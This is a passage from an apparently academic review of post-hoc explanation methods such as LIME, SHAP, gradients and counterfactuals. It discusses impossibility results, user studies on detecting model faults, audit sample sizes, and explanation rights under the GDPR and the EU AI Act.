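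Gradients do better on questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues claim that there is always a neighbourhood small enough for the gradient to show reliably whether the score is sensitive to a feature. This is true of any given differentiable model, but no single neighbourhood works for all of them. For example, the function k·x² has zero slope at x = 0 for every k, but with a large enough k it changes by any chosen amount within any given distance. The claim therefore needs a limit on curvature, as does Günther and colleagues' positive result.

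### Typical models

The theorem concerns the worst model for each rule, so a typical user might still do well. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this first on simple polynomials. For example, if f = a·x² − x, where a follows a standard normal distribution, and the reference values have mean 0 and mean square 0.6, then at x = 1 the slope is 2a − 1 and the attribution is 0.4a − 1. These have opposite signs when a is between 0.5 and 2.5, which happens about 30 percent of the time.

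Bilodeau and colleagues report that the signs generally conflict 25 to 50 percent of the time for such polynomials, but their stated condition on the reference data is not quite sufficient to guarantee this. If every reference value is 0.8, the condition holds, but the signs conflict only about 2 percent of the time. Even for models this simple, how often an attribution's sign misleads depends heavily on the reference dataset.

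They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They explained 20 test cases per network, then varied one feature at a time by up to 10 percent of its range. One task was to predict whether raising the feature would increase the score more than lowering it, and the other was to identify the features to which the score was most sensitive. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to the level of guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method was clearly better than guessing on images.

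These results are good evidence against a common way of reading attributions. The test for the first task predicted an increase whenever the attribution was above a threshold, and the test for the second treated features with large attributions as sensitive. Both readings can fail even for a linear income rule, where earning more always raises the score but a below-average income has a negative SHAP value and an average income has a value of zero. The experiments therefore don't show that the trained networks were too irregular for a better reading to work.

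People do read SHAP values this way. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the measure of patients' survival.

The alternative that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend is to decide what one wants to know and query the model directly. Suppose the score can change by at most L per unit of a feature, and an auditor wants to detect any change of at least ε within a distance δ. A score that changes by ε somewhere must differ from its starting value over a whole stretch of inputs, so random queries will eventually find the change. Their formula for the probability that n queries succeed is

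1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries have a 92 percent chance of finding the change. Checking ten features that may change together takes roughly 20,000 queries for a chance above 90 percent. The guarantee requires a known limit L, and the impossibility theorem would still apply to SHAP under the same limit.

### Advice that has to jump

An applicant who wants to change a decision needs an explanation that points towards a change that would work. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) call an attribution method recourse sensitive if it gives such an explanation whenever a change that would work is within the applicant's reach. They also require the method to be continuous, meaning that small enough changes in the input cause only small changes in the explanation. They prove that for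 almost any goal that depends on the model's scores before and after the change, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method is both recourse sensitive and continuous.

They illustrate this with an automatic check of profile pictures, inspired by van Erven's failed attempts to get a picture accepted for a Dutch transport card. The program squares the difference in brightness between the person and the background, and rejects the picture if the result is too small. The user can fix a rejected picture by making the background either darker or lighter.

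The conflict occurs even with f = x². Suppose a user wants to raise the score by at least 0.5 and can change x by at most 1. Increasing x works if x is at least −0.25, and decreasing x works if x is at most 0.25. The attribution must therefore be negative for x below −0.25 and positive for x above 0.25. If it is continuous, it must equal zero somewhere in between. A zero attribution gives the user no direction, although moving either way from that point could reach the goal.

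Existing methods fail one demand or the other. SmoothGrad returns 2x, which is continuous but equals zero at x = 0, so it gives no direction there. For one rejected picture, LIME, SHAP and the gradient methods each gave every pixel the same number, but brightening all the pixels equally doesn't improve the contrast. Counterfactuals always point to a change that works, but that change can be discontinuous. If a model accepts everything outside a circle, the nearest accepted point switches from one side to the other as the input passes through the centre.

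Both demands can be met for some models. Suppose a user wants to be accepted and the accepted inputs form a convex set, meaning that everything on a straight line between two accepted inputs is also accepted. The nearest counterfactual then always works and never jumps. A linear credit rule has this property. For models with only one input feature, Fokkema and colleagues give an exact condition that covers users who aren't yet satisfied. Those who have an option must divide into two groups that don't touch, one advised to increase the feature and the other advised to decrease it. The picture check fails this condition because people who could do either connect the two groups.

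Quadratic models are ordinary enough that the conflict matters in practice, but continuity is a questionable requirement in these cases, because two people with almost identical pictures can receive opposite advice and both succeed by following it. Fokkema and colleagues also think useful advice should take priority. They suggest listing all the options, because a list can change gradually where a single recommendation has to jump. They warn that many people may be close to an input where the nearest counterfactual jumps, even if such inputs are rare.

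*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a related result for rankings of correlated features. It assumes only that equally good models can rank two features in opposite orders, as with the two banks that score identical borrowers, one by job alone and the other by home alone. A faithful ranking puts the job first at one bank and the home first at the other, so it can't stay the same across equally good models. Often the smallest concession is to leave the two features unranked. A computer has checked that the proof's logic is sound, but this doesn't establish that a ranking ought to stay the same when the model changes.

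### Guarantees from many SHAP values

Scientists often average a feature's absolute SHAP values over a dataset and drop the feature if the average is small. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe, because a feature can have an interventional SHAP value of exactly zero for every person in the data and still affect the predictions.

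Their example is a function on a ring, but a smaller one is enough. Suppose a bank scores four equally common kinds of borrower as follows. Brackets mark combinations that don't occur among real borrowers.

| | Low debts | Average debts | High debts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | (3) | −1 | (3) |
| Average income | 0 | (0) | 0 |
| High income | (−3) | 1 | (−3) |

Among real borrowers, the score is −1 for a low income, 0 for an average one and 1 for a high one. Suppose a borrower has a high income and average debts. Learning her income first lowers the expected score from 0 to −1, because SHAP combines her high income with the debts of other borrowers. Learning her debts first leaves the expected score at 0, and learning her income then raises it to 1. The SHAP value of her income is the average of these two changes, −1 and 1, which is zero. Income also gets a SHAP value of zero for every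 other real borrower. Yet debts alone don't determine the score, because borrowers with average debts can score either −1 or 1.

To fix this, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose shuffling each column of the data independently and computing the SHAP values on the shuffled records. In the example, these records include people with high incomes and high debts, whose SHAP value for income is −2, so the average absolute value for income rises from 0 to 0.5. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero for every possible combination of feature values if and only if the model's score doesn't depend on that feature anywhere among those combinations.

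The proof writes the SHAP value as the difference between two weighted averages, A over sets of known features that include the feature in question and B over sets that don't. If the SHAP value is always zero, A equals B. Since B can't depend on the feature, neither can A. The proof then shows that A preserves enough detail about the model to reconstruct it, and that if A doesn't depend on the feature, the model doesn't either.

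This guarantee holds even if the model is complex. It uses SHAP values from the whole range of inputs, while Günther and colleagues' negative theorems start from a single explanation. A version for small but non-zero averages also covers KernelSHAP, with an error term for the limited sample, even if KernelSHAP approximates the true SHAP values poorly.

But the approximate guarantee is weak. If scores lie between 0 and 1, there are d features and the average absolute SHAP value is at most ε, then some function that ignores the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. Predicting 0.5 for everyone never has a mean squared error above 0.25, so with ten features the guarantee is informative only if ε is below 0.0025. The error is also an average over the shuffled records. If shuffling rarely produces people like the real borrowers, a function that ignores income could match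 the model well on the shuffled records and still match it poorly for the real borrowers.

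## Do the explanations help developers, the people affected, or auditors?

An explanation that proves little about a model can still be a useful hint to someone who can follow it up. Following up is easiest in what Bordt and colleagues call cooperative contexts, where the person providing the explanation has no reason to mislead the person receiving it. Debugging is one such context, and so, to a degree, is a company's work with doctors on a system for detecting skin cancer.

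Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism of explanations to adversarial contexts, such as a dispute over a refused loan, and expect explanations to be useful in cooperative ones. Experiments support that expectation for some faults, mainly those a developer already has in mind.

### Faults that a developer already suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, planted faults in image classifiers and checked whether 15 attribution methods, including LIME and KernelSHAP, would reveal them. One classifier had to tell birds from dogs, but every bird in its training pictures appeared in front of sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest. It could sort, with 97 percent accuracy, pictures of sky and bamboo that contained no animals, so it had clearly learned the backgrounds.

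Most of the attributions showed that the model relied on the background. Adebayo and colleagues compared each one with a reference map that put all the weight on the background, using a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. LIME scored 0.88 and KernelSHAP 0.78, and no method scored lower than KernelSHAP. These scores overstate the match, because the pattern of weights in the reference map came from the method's own explanation of the background alone. With a plainer reference map, LIME scored 0.59 and KernelSHAP 0.58, while two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. A random map scored almost zero, so LIME and KernelSHAP did detect the fault.

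Other faults were harder to see. When 10 percent of the training pictures had the wrong label, the explanations of those pictures looked much like those from a network trained with the right labels, with similarities from 0.73 to 0.99. Adebayo and colleagues also compared explanations of clothing pictures from a network trained on clothing and one trained on handwritten digits. The two gradient maps had a similarity of 0.70, but their pixel rankings had almost no correlation. Someone looking at the map from the digit network would see the outline of a garment and might think the network could recognize clothes.

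They then asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. The testers saw photographs, the model's predictions and attribution maps, and said whether they would recommend selling the model, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table shows the median ratings.

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
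| Sound | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The testers rejected the model with wrong labels because they saw it name the wrong breeds, and few used the maps. For the model that relied on the background, most testers noticed that the maps did not highlight what they expected. Two of the three methods helped, lowering the median rating from 4 to 2, but the ratings varied widely and some testers still recommended the model. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people can judge dog breeds for themselves. They might rely more on the maps in a task where they could not judge the answers.

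### Faults that nobody suspects

Suppose an engineer receives a network that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and, unknown to her, relies on a tag that one hospital prints on its images. Such faults occur in practice. One network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations would alert an engineer to this kind of fault.

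They added a cue (a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to one class of training pictures. They counted a model as faulty if adding the cue to other pictures made it predict that class more than 85 percent of the time, and as sound if it did so less than 10 percent of the time. They then made three comparisons.

| Question | Explanations compared |
|---|---|
| Does the method reveal a known cue? | faulty model's explanation of a picture with the cue, and a map that highlights only the cue |
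| Would it arouse suspicion of an unknown cue? | faulty and sound models' explanations of pictures without the cue |
| Does it cause false alarms? | faulty and sound models' explanations of pictures with the cue |

The attribution methods revealed the tag and the stripes when the researchers knew what to look for, but they did worse on the blur. No method conclusively revealed an unknown cue. The attributions also falsely suggested that a sound model relied on a cue. The study's attribution methods were plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation, so the results are only indirect evidence about LIME and SHAP.

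Part of the difficulty is that each explanation covers only one image, so the attribution map for an X-ray without a tag cannot highlight one. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise developers to generate explanations for images that contain the suspected cue, and for the class associated with it, but developers can do this only if they already suspect a particular cue.

They also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants judged a dog breed classifier using SmoothGrad, TCAV, a ranking of training examples by their influence on the prediction, or predictions alone. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept the user defines, such as stripes. No explanation helped participants detect the fault unless the researchers had warned them about possible cues. Even then, only TCAV helped, and only for visible cues.

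LIME did better with the snow behind the wolves and the word "Posting" in the newsgroup posts. Each cue was a separate, easily named part of the input and appeared in the examples people looked at. A blurred background has no clear location. Adebayo and colleagues report that in similar tests on text by Bastings and others, success depended on the task, the cue and the dataset.

Cardozo, Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, dispute the negative result, arguing that earlier ways of evaluating explanations have serious weaknesses and that some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown cues. They also call for new techniques to make better use of the information. This is compatible with the study of 200 people, because a statistical comparison of many explanations could pick up differences that someone looking at a few pictures would miss. But an engineer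 with only one model has no sound version to compare it with.

### How data scientists read the charts

Even a correct explanation can fail if the reader misunderstands it. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed and interviewed 11 data scientists at work and surveyed another 197. The participants used the standard SHAP software and a tool that plots the curves of a GAM. The researchers concluded that data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Few participants could accurately describe what the charts showed.

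One of the tools displays GAMs, so these results do not support the view that only post-hoc explanations cause confusion. The curves of a GAM are the model itself, yet people can still misread them. Replacing a complex model with a simple one therefore prevents mismatches between explanation and model, but not misreading.

Experience seems to change how people use the tools. Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed and interviewed 23 data scientists and found that curiosity drove the novices, while the experts cared about efficiency and were more cautious. Interviews can reveal such habits but are a poor way to test whether cautious users detect more faults.

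Experiments on images have had mixed results on how much people learn from explanations. Adebayo and colleagues cite a study by Alqaraawi and others in which an attribution method improved people's understanding of a classifier but was of limited use for predicting its output on new images. They also cite a large study by Nguyen and others in which attributions were no more effective than showing people the most similar training images.

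### Mistaking the model for the world

Scientists also work in a cooperative context, since they have no reason to mislead themselves. But they often want to learn about the world, whereas an explanation describes a model. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Ragodos, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 700 business papers that cited LIME or SHAP and found 150 that had used them to explain a model. About 63 of these (42 percent) treated the explanations as evidence about the data. One, for example, claimed that SHAP showed what really drives hotel guests' satisfaction and advised managers to plan their services accordingly.

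Such a conclusion requires that the explanation describe the model correctly and that the model describe the relationship in the data correctly. Ragodos and colleagues tested both together on simulated data, in which the outcome was a weighted sum of the features with known weights. They checked whether the explanations gave each feature the right sign, ranked the features in the right order and identified the most important ones. LIME and SHAP usually did not match the true weights, even when the features were independent and the model predicted well. The match got worse as the number of features grew.

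SHAP compares each applicant with the average, so the sign of a SHAP value doesn't necessarily show the direction of a feature's effect. The bank awarded 2 points per year in the job, and its applicant was two years below the average, so her SHAP value was −4. Someone who took the sign to show the direction of the effect would conclude that staying longer in a job lowers the score. If half of the borrowers are below average, this reading is wrong for half of them, however accurate the model is.

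Ragodos and colleagues suggest dividing each SHAP value by the difference between the person's feature value and the average. In the example, −4 divided by −2 gives 2, the correct coefficient. This fails for people whose value is exactly average, and for a curved model the result is not a local slope. Averaging the explanations of several accurate models also showed promise, but combining LIME with SHAP did not help.

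The 42 percent figure is the share of papers that drew a certain kind of conclusion, and some of those conclusions may be true. A researcher who plots SHAP values against the feature, instead of reading the sign of one value, can see the direction of the effect in an additive model. This tells her about the model, and she still needs separate evidence that the same holds in the data. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them. A developer treats a suspicious word the same way, and this approach keeps most of what makes explanations useful in cooperative contexts.

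### The argument about contested decisions

A refused applicant usually can't run such a follow-up test. Bordt and colleagues argue that explanations don't help her and that better algorithms won't change this. Their argument has four steps.

1. People want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or do better next time. An explanation serves these purposes only if it is true.
2. A complex model has no single true reason for its decision.
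3. The supplier can therefore choose among many plausible explanations, and has an interest in choosing one that nobody can use against it.
4. An examiner who wants to check the explanation must be able to query the model. But then she could test the model directly and ignore the explanation.

They conclude that explanations of individual decisions are useless or harmful in a dispute. The explanations do harm by making a decision seem objective or justified when it wasn't.

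The claim about trust rests on a comparison with human experts. We may trust a doctor who explains her decisions because we can compare her explanations with what happens later or ask a colleague. If she invents reasons, she risks losing our trust. A bank risks little if it invents reasons for refusing a person it will never deal with again.

Bordt and colleagues argue on two grounds that there is no true reason for a model's decision. First, a model uses only the features in its data. If smoking caused a patient's disease but nobody recorded who smoked, an explanation might point to age instead. Second, even for the features a model does use, there is no unique mathematical way to measure how much each contributed. This leaves the supplier free to choose how to explain a decision, and the experiments with different methods, reference groups and equally accurate models have shown how much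 that choice can change the explanation.

For the last step, Bordt and colleagues consider two levels of access an examiner might have. An examiner who can only submit inputs can use her own dataset to check whether the model approves men and women at the same rate, or whether it approves equal shares of the men and women who would repay. An examiner who also has the source code and training data can retrain the model and try other settings. She still can't prove the bank's explanation is the correct one, because other explanations would be just as defensible.

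The weak point is the move from the second step to the conclusion, because several explanations can be true even if none is uniquely true. For the linear score, a SHAP value of −4 for time in the job and a coefficient of 2 are both correct. A bank can therefore tell the truth and still choose the least damaging of several true statements. This selection is what hurts the applicant, and rules can limit it. A regulator could prescribe the method, its settings and the reference group, much as accounting rules prescribe one way to value a building where several would be reasonable. Bordt and colleagues doubt that anyone can find uniquely reasonable settings, but a prescribed convention needn't be uniquely reasonable to stop the bank from choosing its own. The bank could still choose among equally accurate models.

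Testing the model directly also requires the examiner to suspect a problem first, as with the hospital tag. If she compares approval rates for men and women, she won't discover that the model penalises a particular postcode. Bordt and colleagues say that more research is needed on what an examiner can find out with queries alone.

### How many decisions an audit would need

Applicants might try to check a bank's explanations without its help by pooling the letters they have received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many letters the applicants would need. The paper treats a local explanation as a region around the applicant and a simple rule meant to predict the model's decisions there. An anchor, such as "applicants with a FICO score of 649 or below are refused", has this form. Gradients and LIME without bins roughly fit it too,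 because they give linear rules for a neighbourhood.

The auditor chooses an acceptable error rate γ for each explanation's rule inside its region. She then receives a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, and must estimate what share of the explanations exceed γ. To check one explanation, she finds other applicants in the sample who fall inside its region and counts how often the rule predicts their decisions correctly.

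If a region covers a tenth of all applicants, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 100 people to check the rule on. If it covers one applicant in 100,000, the sample will probably contain none apart from the person who received the explanation. The crucial quantity is therefore λ, the share of the population in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that for any method of auditing there are a model and a set of explanations that defeat it. Unless the sample is larger than roughly

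c / (ε·λ),

the auditor's estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time. Here ε is the error she tolerates in her estimate, c is a constant, and the exact formula has a power of λ slightly below 1. They also describe a method that succeeds with a sample of about

1/ε₂² + 1/(λ·γ²·ε₁²),

leaving out constants and logarithms, where ε₁ is the tolerance on the error rate γ and ε₂ the tolerance on the final share. Both formulas grow in nearly the same way as the regions shrink.

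The region an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct a population on three concentric spheres, where the model gives one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite on the other two. Any linear rule for a ball around a person on the outer sphere is wrong for at least a sixth of the people in the ball, unless the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that limit is one person in 1.16 billion.

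This example is artificial, and the lower bound describes the worst case, so a particular bank's explanations may be easier to audit. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider anchors auditable for tables with few features. However, the analysis makes the auditor's task easier by assuming that each explanation comes with the region where it applies. LIME reports coefficients but not that region. SHAP values don't fit the framework, because nobody has specified a region or a rule that they correspond to.

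The auditor in this analysis can't choose whom to ask about. An official examiner who can submit her own cases has a large advantage, because she can choose them all from one region. If 300 realistic applications from that region all follow the rule, she can be 95 percent confident that it fails for fewer than 1 percent of such applicants, however rare they are in the population. She must know what realistic applications in that region look like, which may be difficult with many features. The result therefore matters most for groups of users and the organisations that support them. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that such groups can never guarantee that explanations are trustworthy, and that an auditor needs more access to the model.

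Passing the audit would not prove much either. If the region contains only the applicant, a rule that repeats the decision she received is perfectly accurate, but she learns nothing new from it.

### What an applicant can do with an imperfect reason

The claim that explanations are redundant applies to an examiner who can query the model. An applicant who has only a letter from the bank can't verify its contents, but she has no better source of information. Whether the letter helps her depends on what she wants to do with it.

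An explanation can help a rejected loan applicant find mistakes in her data. If the bank's letter lists debts of £30,000 as a main reason and she owes £3,000, she can demand a correction, and it hardly matters whether LIME, SHAP or a clerk identified the debts. A counterfactual explanation also commits the bank to a specific claim. If the bank said she would get the loan with an income of £45,000 but refuses her again at that income, using the same model and with her other details unchanged, she can show that the explanation was false.

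A complaint only has to give an authority or a court a reason to examine the model, not prove discrimination at the outset. The examiner can then run the direct tests that Bordt and colleagues favour. An explanation that mentions gender would be a strong reason to investigate, because the bank had every incentive to leave it out. Even this evidence can mislead, since observational SHAP may credit a feature that the model doesn't use. An explanation that omits gender provides no reassurance, because a supplier can easily arrange the omission.

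The same letter could discourage someone who has good grounds to complain, if the listed reasons sound harmless. None of the user studies described above followed people who were contesting decisions about themselves, so they can't show which effect is more common. Bordt and colleagues show that a supplier can make explanations useless for complaints, but not that the explanations people actually receive are useless.

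### What EU law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. Article 15 lets them ask for it after the decision. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in a recital, which is not legally binding. Legal scholars argued for years about whether the binding articles also contained one, and Bordt and colleagues expected the EU's Court of Justice to settle the question.

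In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled on the case of a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet (Case C-203/22). It held that Article 15 of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a description of every step is not enough. It may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. A company that wants to protect trade secrets must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

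Bordt and colleagues analysed only a draft of the AI Act, which in their view contained no general duty to explain. Article 86 of the final Act added a right to an explanation, which differs from the right under the GDPR.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | decisions with such effects that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, if the person considers them harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
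| Who must explain | the organisation responsible for the personal data | the organisation that uses the system |
| What it must explain | the procedure and principles applied to the person's data | the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision |

Most systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness are classed as high-risk. Article 86 can also cover decisions a loan officer makes with the help of a score, whereas the GDPR's rules focus on decisions made solely by automated means. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

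The Act as originally adopted made the right to an explanation in Article 86 applicable from 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, then postponed the duties for high-risk systems. This does not in itself move the date for Article 86, because those duties are in Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. But Chapter III also contains the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and if those rules don't yet apply, a bank could argue that Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Whether applicants can already use the right depends on the amended wording of Article 113, which sets the Act's starting dates.

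### Could LIME or SHAP meet these duties?

Neither provision requires a particular algorithm. A bank that sends only a chart of SHAP values would struggle to meet the standard in C-203/22, because the chart doesn't describe a procedure. Naming the reference group would make the numbers understandable, but the chart still wouldn't show how different data would have changed the result. In the toy model, for example, the home had a SHAP value of 0.75 but was worth 2 points to an applicant with a job.

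LIME comes closer to the Court's suggestion in form, because its coefficients are slopes when features aren't binned. But these slopes are averages over a neighbourhood whose width the bank chooses, and even an accurate slope doesn't show whether a realistic change would have got the applicant her loan. The bank can check this by entering the changed application into its own model. A short list of such results would match the Court's suggestion more directly than LIME or SHAP does, and it would be accurate however complex the model is. The bank could still choose which changes to list.

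Article 86 requires an explanation of the AI system's role in the decision, which LIME and SHAP cannot supply. They don't show whether a loan officer could overrule the score, or how often one does. They could help identify the main elements of the decision if the bank explains what the numbers measure. Günther and colleagues find it hard to imagine that local post-hoc explanations in their current form would be appropriate under the Act, and think such explanations would need additional information, such as a guarantee that the explanation also holds for similar applicants. Their doubt concerns models that could be arbitrarily complex, so it mostly wouldn't apply to a bank that disclosed a simple scoring rule.

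The rule on trade secrets in C-203/22 may help applicants more than any chart. If the authority or court receives enough information to run the model, it can test the decision without relying on the bank's explanation, like the examiner Bordt and colleagues describe.

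## Must a method's mechanics be understood before anyone relies on it?

A court that runs a bank's model on changed applications doesn't need to know how LIME or SHAP works, but someone who relies on the numbers these methods produce may. In 2023, amid criticism that the methods were unstable or didn't provide the understanding people wanted, Bordt and von Luxburg called understanding precisely how they work "a good first step".

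A stronger claim is that nobody should rely on a method until someone has worked out exactly what it returns. Bordt and von Luxburg don't make this claim, but one can argue for it in three steps.

1. Nobody can test an explanation against the correct one, because nobody knows the correct one.
2. What an explanation means depends on what the method computes.
3. So nobody can say what a method is good for until someone has characterised that computation.

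The cautious claim is hard to dispute, since an auditor without the formulas couldn't tell why income drops out of a LIME explanation that uses five bins. The stronger claim depends on both premises.

### Is there nothing to test an explanation against?

Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, notes that researchers rarely have a true explanation to compare with, and still dispute whether one exists. That seems right for a bank's forest of 1,000 trees, but researchers can construct cases in which they know the answer, for example by planting a fault. Sarpong and Commey describe such a test, which Bastings and others devised for text classifiers. The researchers add an artificial word that reveals the label, verify that the trained model relies on it, and check whether an explanation method ranks it among the most important words. They verify the model's reliance because a model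 might ignore the word, in which case a method would be right to leave it out.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, recommend testing explanations on artificial data in which researchers know which features are statistically related to the outcome. An explanation fails if it gives weight to any other feature. LIME, SHAP, gradients and several other methods fail because they give weight to suppressor variables, which contain no information about the outcome by themselves but help a model correct another feature.

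Their example is a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Suppose the risk depends on how far a patient's blood pressure is above normal for her age, and normal is 100 plus half her age. A good model is then

f = pressure − 100 − age/2.

Suppose the average patient is 40 years old with a blood pressure of 120, which gives an average score of 0. A 60-year-old with a pressure of 150 scores 20. Interventional SHAP assigns +30 to her blood pressure and −10 to her age, although age alone does not predict risk. Observational SHAP also assigns age a nonzero value. If age and the excess over normal are independent, normally distributed and equally responsible for the variation in blood pressure, the values are +17.5 for blood pressure and +2.5 for age.

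Haufe and colleagues count any such credit as a failure. But the formula does subtract points for age, so −10 is the correct answer for an auditor who asks how the formula uses age. A doctor would be wrong to conclude from it that older patients are at lower risk. Haufe and colleagues also mention a developer who wants to find out which features a model uses so that she can remove the others. Removing age from this model would make its predictions worse.

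The first premise is therefore false as stated. An explanation can be tested once someone has decided what it should show, and the right answer for one purpose may be wrong for another. Constructed cases are better at showing that a method fails than at confirming that it works, because they can't cover everything that occurs in real data, as Haufe and colleagues acknowledge.

With real data, researchers often test a method by deleting the features it ranks highest and measuring how much the predictions worsen. Sarpong and Commey explain that the predictions may worsen merely because the model receives unfamiliar inputs, which is why Hooker and others retrain the model after deleting the features. Sarpong and Commey also cite Tomsett and others, who found that the method that did best on one such measure often did worst on another. Researchers who use these tests must still decide what an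 explanation should show.

### Does the meaning depend on the computation?

The second premise is true of LIME. Haufe and colleagues point out that LIME's inventors never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm serves as the definition of importance. To find out what a coefficient of 13.3 means, a user has to work through the calculation or rely on someone who has. In *Position*, which calls for more work on the foundations of explainability, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) add that LIME's neighbourhood setting has no stated meaning either, so users can change it without knowing what aspect of the explanation it is meant to control.

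By contrast, a counterfactual such as "the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" means the same thing whichever algorithm found that figure.

SHAP falls between the two. Shapley's formula defines the number exactly, but few people could tell from it that a feature's effects can cancel out and leave a value of zero. The premise therefore supports requiring that LIME and SHAP be analysed before anyone interprets their numbers. It gives much less reason to analyse a method whose output is a plain claim that someone can check.

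### Which failures did researchers predict by analysis?

Researchers discovered the main failures of these methods in several ways. This counts against the argument's conclusion, which implies that they could have learned little about the methods before theorists analysed them.

| Failure | How researchers found it |
|---|---|
| Nearly identical inputs get different explanations | experiment; analysis of LIME's bins later suggested one cause |
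| Guided Backpropagation's maps barely depend on what the network learned | experiment |
| People miss a faulty cue that nobody has warned them about | experiment |
| A model can hide discrimination from LIME and SHAP | reasoning about off-data inputs, then experiment |
| A change of bins can remove a feature from LIME's explanation | analysis, then experiment |
| A feature that the model uses can have a SHAP value of zero | analysis |
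| Features unrelated to the outcome get credit | analysis and simulation |
| SHAP is little better than guessing at the effect of small changes | theorem and experiment in the same paper |

Researchers reported the first two failures in 2018, before the theoretical papers on LIME appeared. A developer who saw the evidence on Guided Backpropagation had good reason to stop using it for debugging, even if she didn't know what it computed. Nobody could have derived the third failure from a formula, because it concerns what people notice.

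Analysis can find failures that experiments easily miss. Someone looking at a SHAP chart has no reason to wonder about a missing bar, and a benchmark that averages over thousands of cases may hide the few in which large effects cancel. A formula also lets users predict failures, for example by working out which bins will remove income from a LIME explanation.

The understanding also has to be of the program that people run, which can differ from what theorists analyse. Garreau and von Luxburg warned in their first paper on LIME that changing the width could make a linear model's coefficient vanish, but they showed in their second that this can't happen with the software's default weights.

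### Trials without a theory

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it relieves pain. They had good evidence that it worked. Perhaps people can likewise rely on an explanation method if trials show that it helps them.

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) describes such a trial, by Senoner and others, in which radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays with the help of an AI system. When the system also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, the radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate, and they were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. This is good evidence that the highlighting helped with that task, and it would be just as good if nobody knew how the highlighting algorithm worked.

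Other trials had worse results. Hatherley and colleagues cite one in which explanations made people and an AI system perform worse together. In another, placebo explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, so measuring trust alone can't show that an explanation is good.

The comparison with drugs also has limits. A drug trial supports a certain dose for a certain kind of patient. LIME's coefficients can change sign when the bins change, so a trial of one setting may tell us little about another unless someone knows which settings matter. A drug also works the same way after the trial, whereas a bank that knows which method an auditor has tested can train a model for which that method gives misleading explanations. And a trial needs an outcome that researchers can measure separately, such as whether a lesion is present. If an applicant wants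 to know whether her gender counted against her, researchers must first decide what fact about the model would answer that question.

Moshkovitz and colleagues consider a similar argument from deep learning, where engineers built networks that worked well before theorists could explain why. They reply that deep learning had a clear measure of progress in the accuracy of its predictions, while explanation research has none. This is a fair description of the field as a whole, but the radiology trial did have such a measure. Moshkovitz and colleagues want more research of that kind, and they suggest a way to do it with fewer trials with people. Researchers would first check that an automatic score, such as stability, predicts how well people do at a particular task, and only then use the score in place of further trials.

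People who would rather test an explanation method than understand its mechanics have to run the tests, and few do. Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project that used explanations. Only 4 had run a user study, and 8 had either not checked faithfulness or taken it for granted. Asked how they chose a method, 18 mentioned ease of implementation or good documentation, and 10 mentioned rigorous research. Even so, 26 said the explanations had helped at least moderately. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer.

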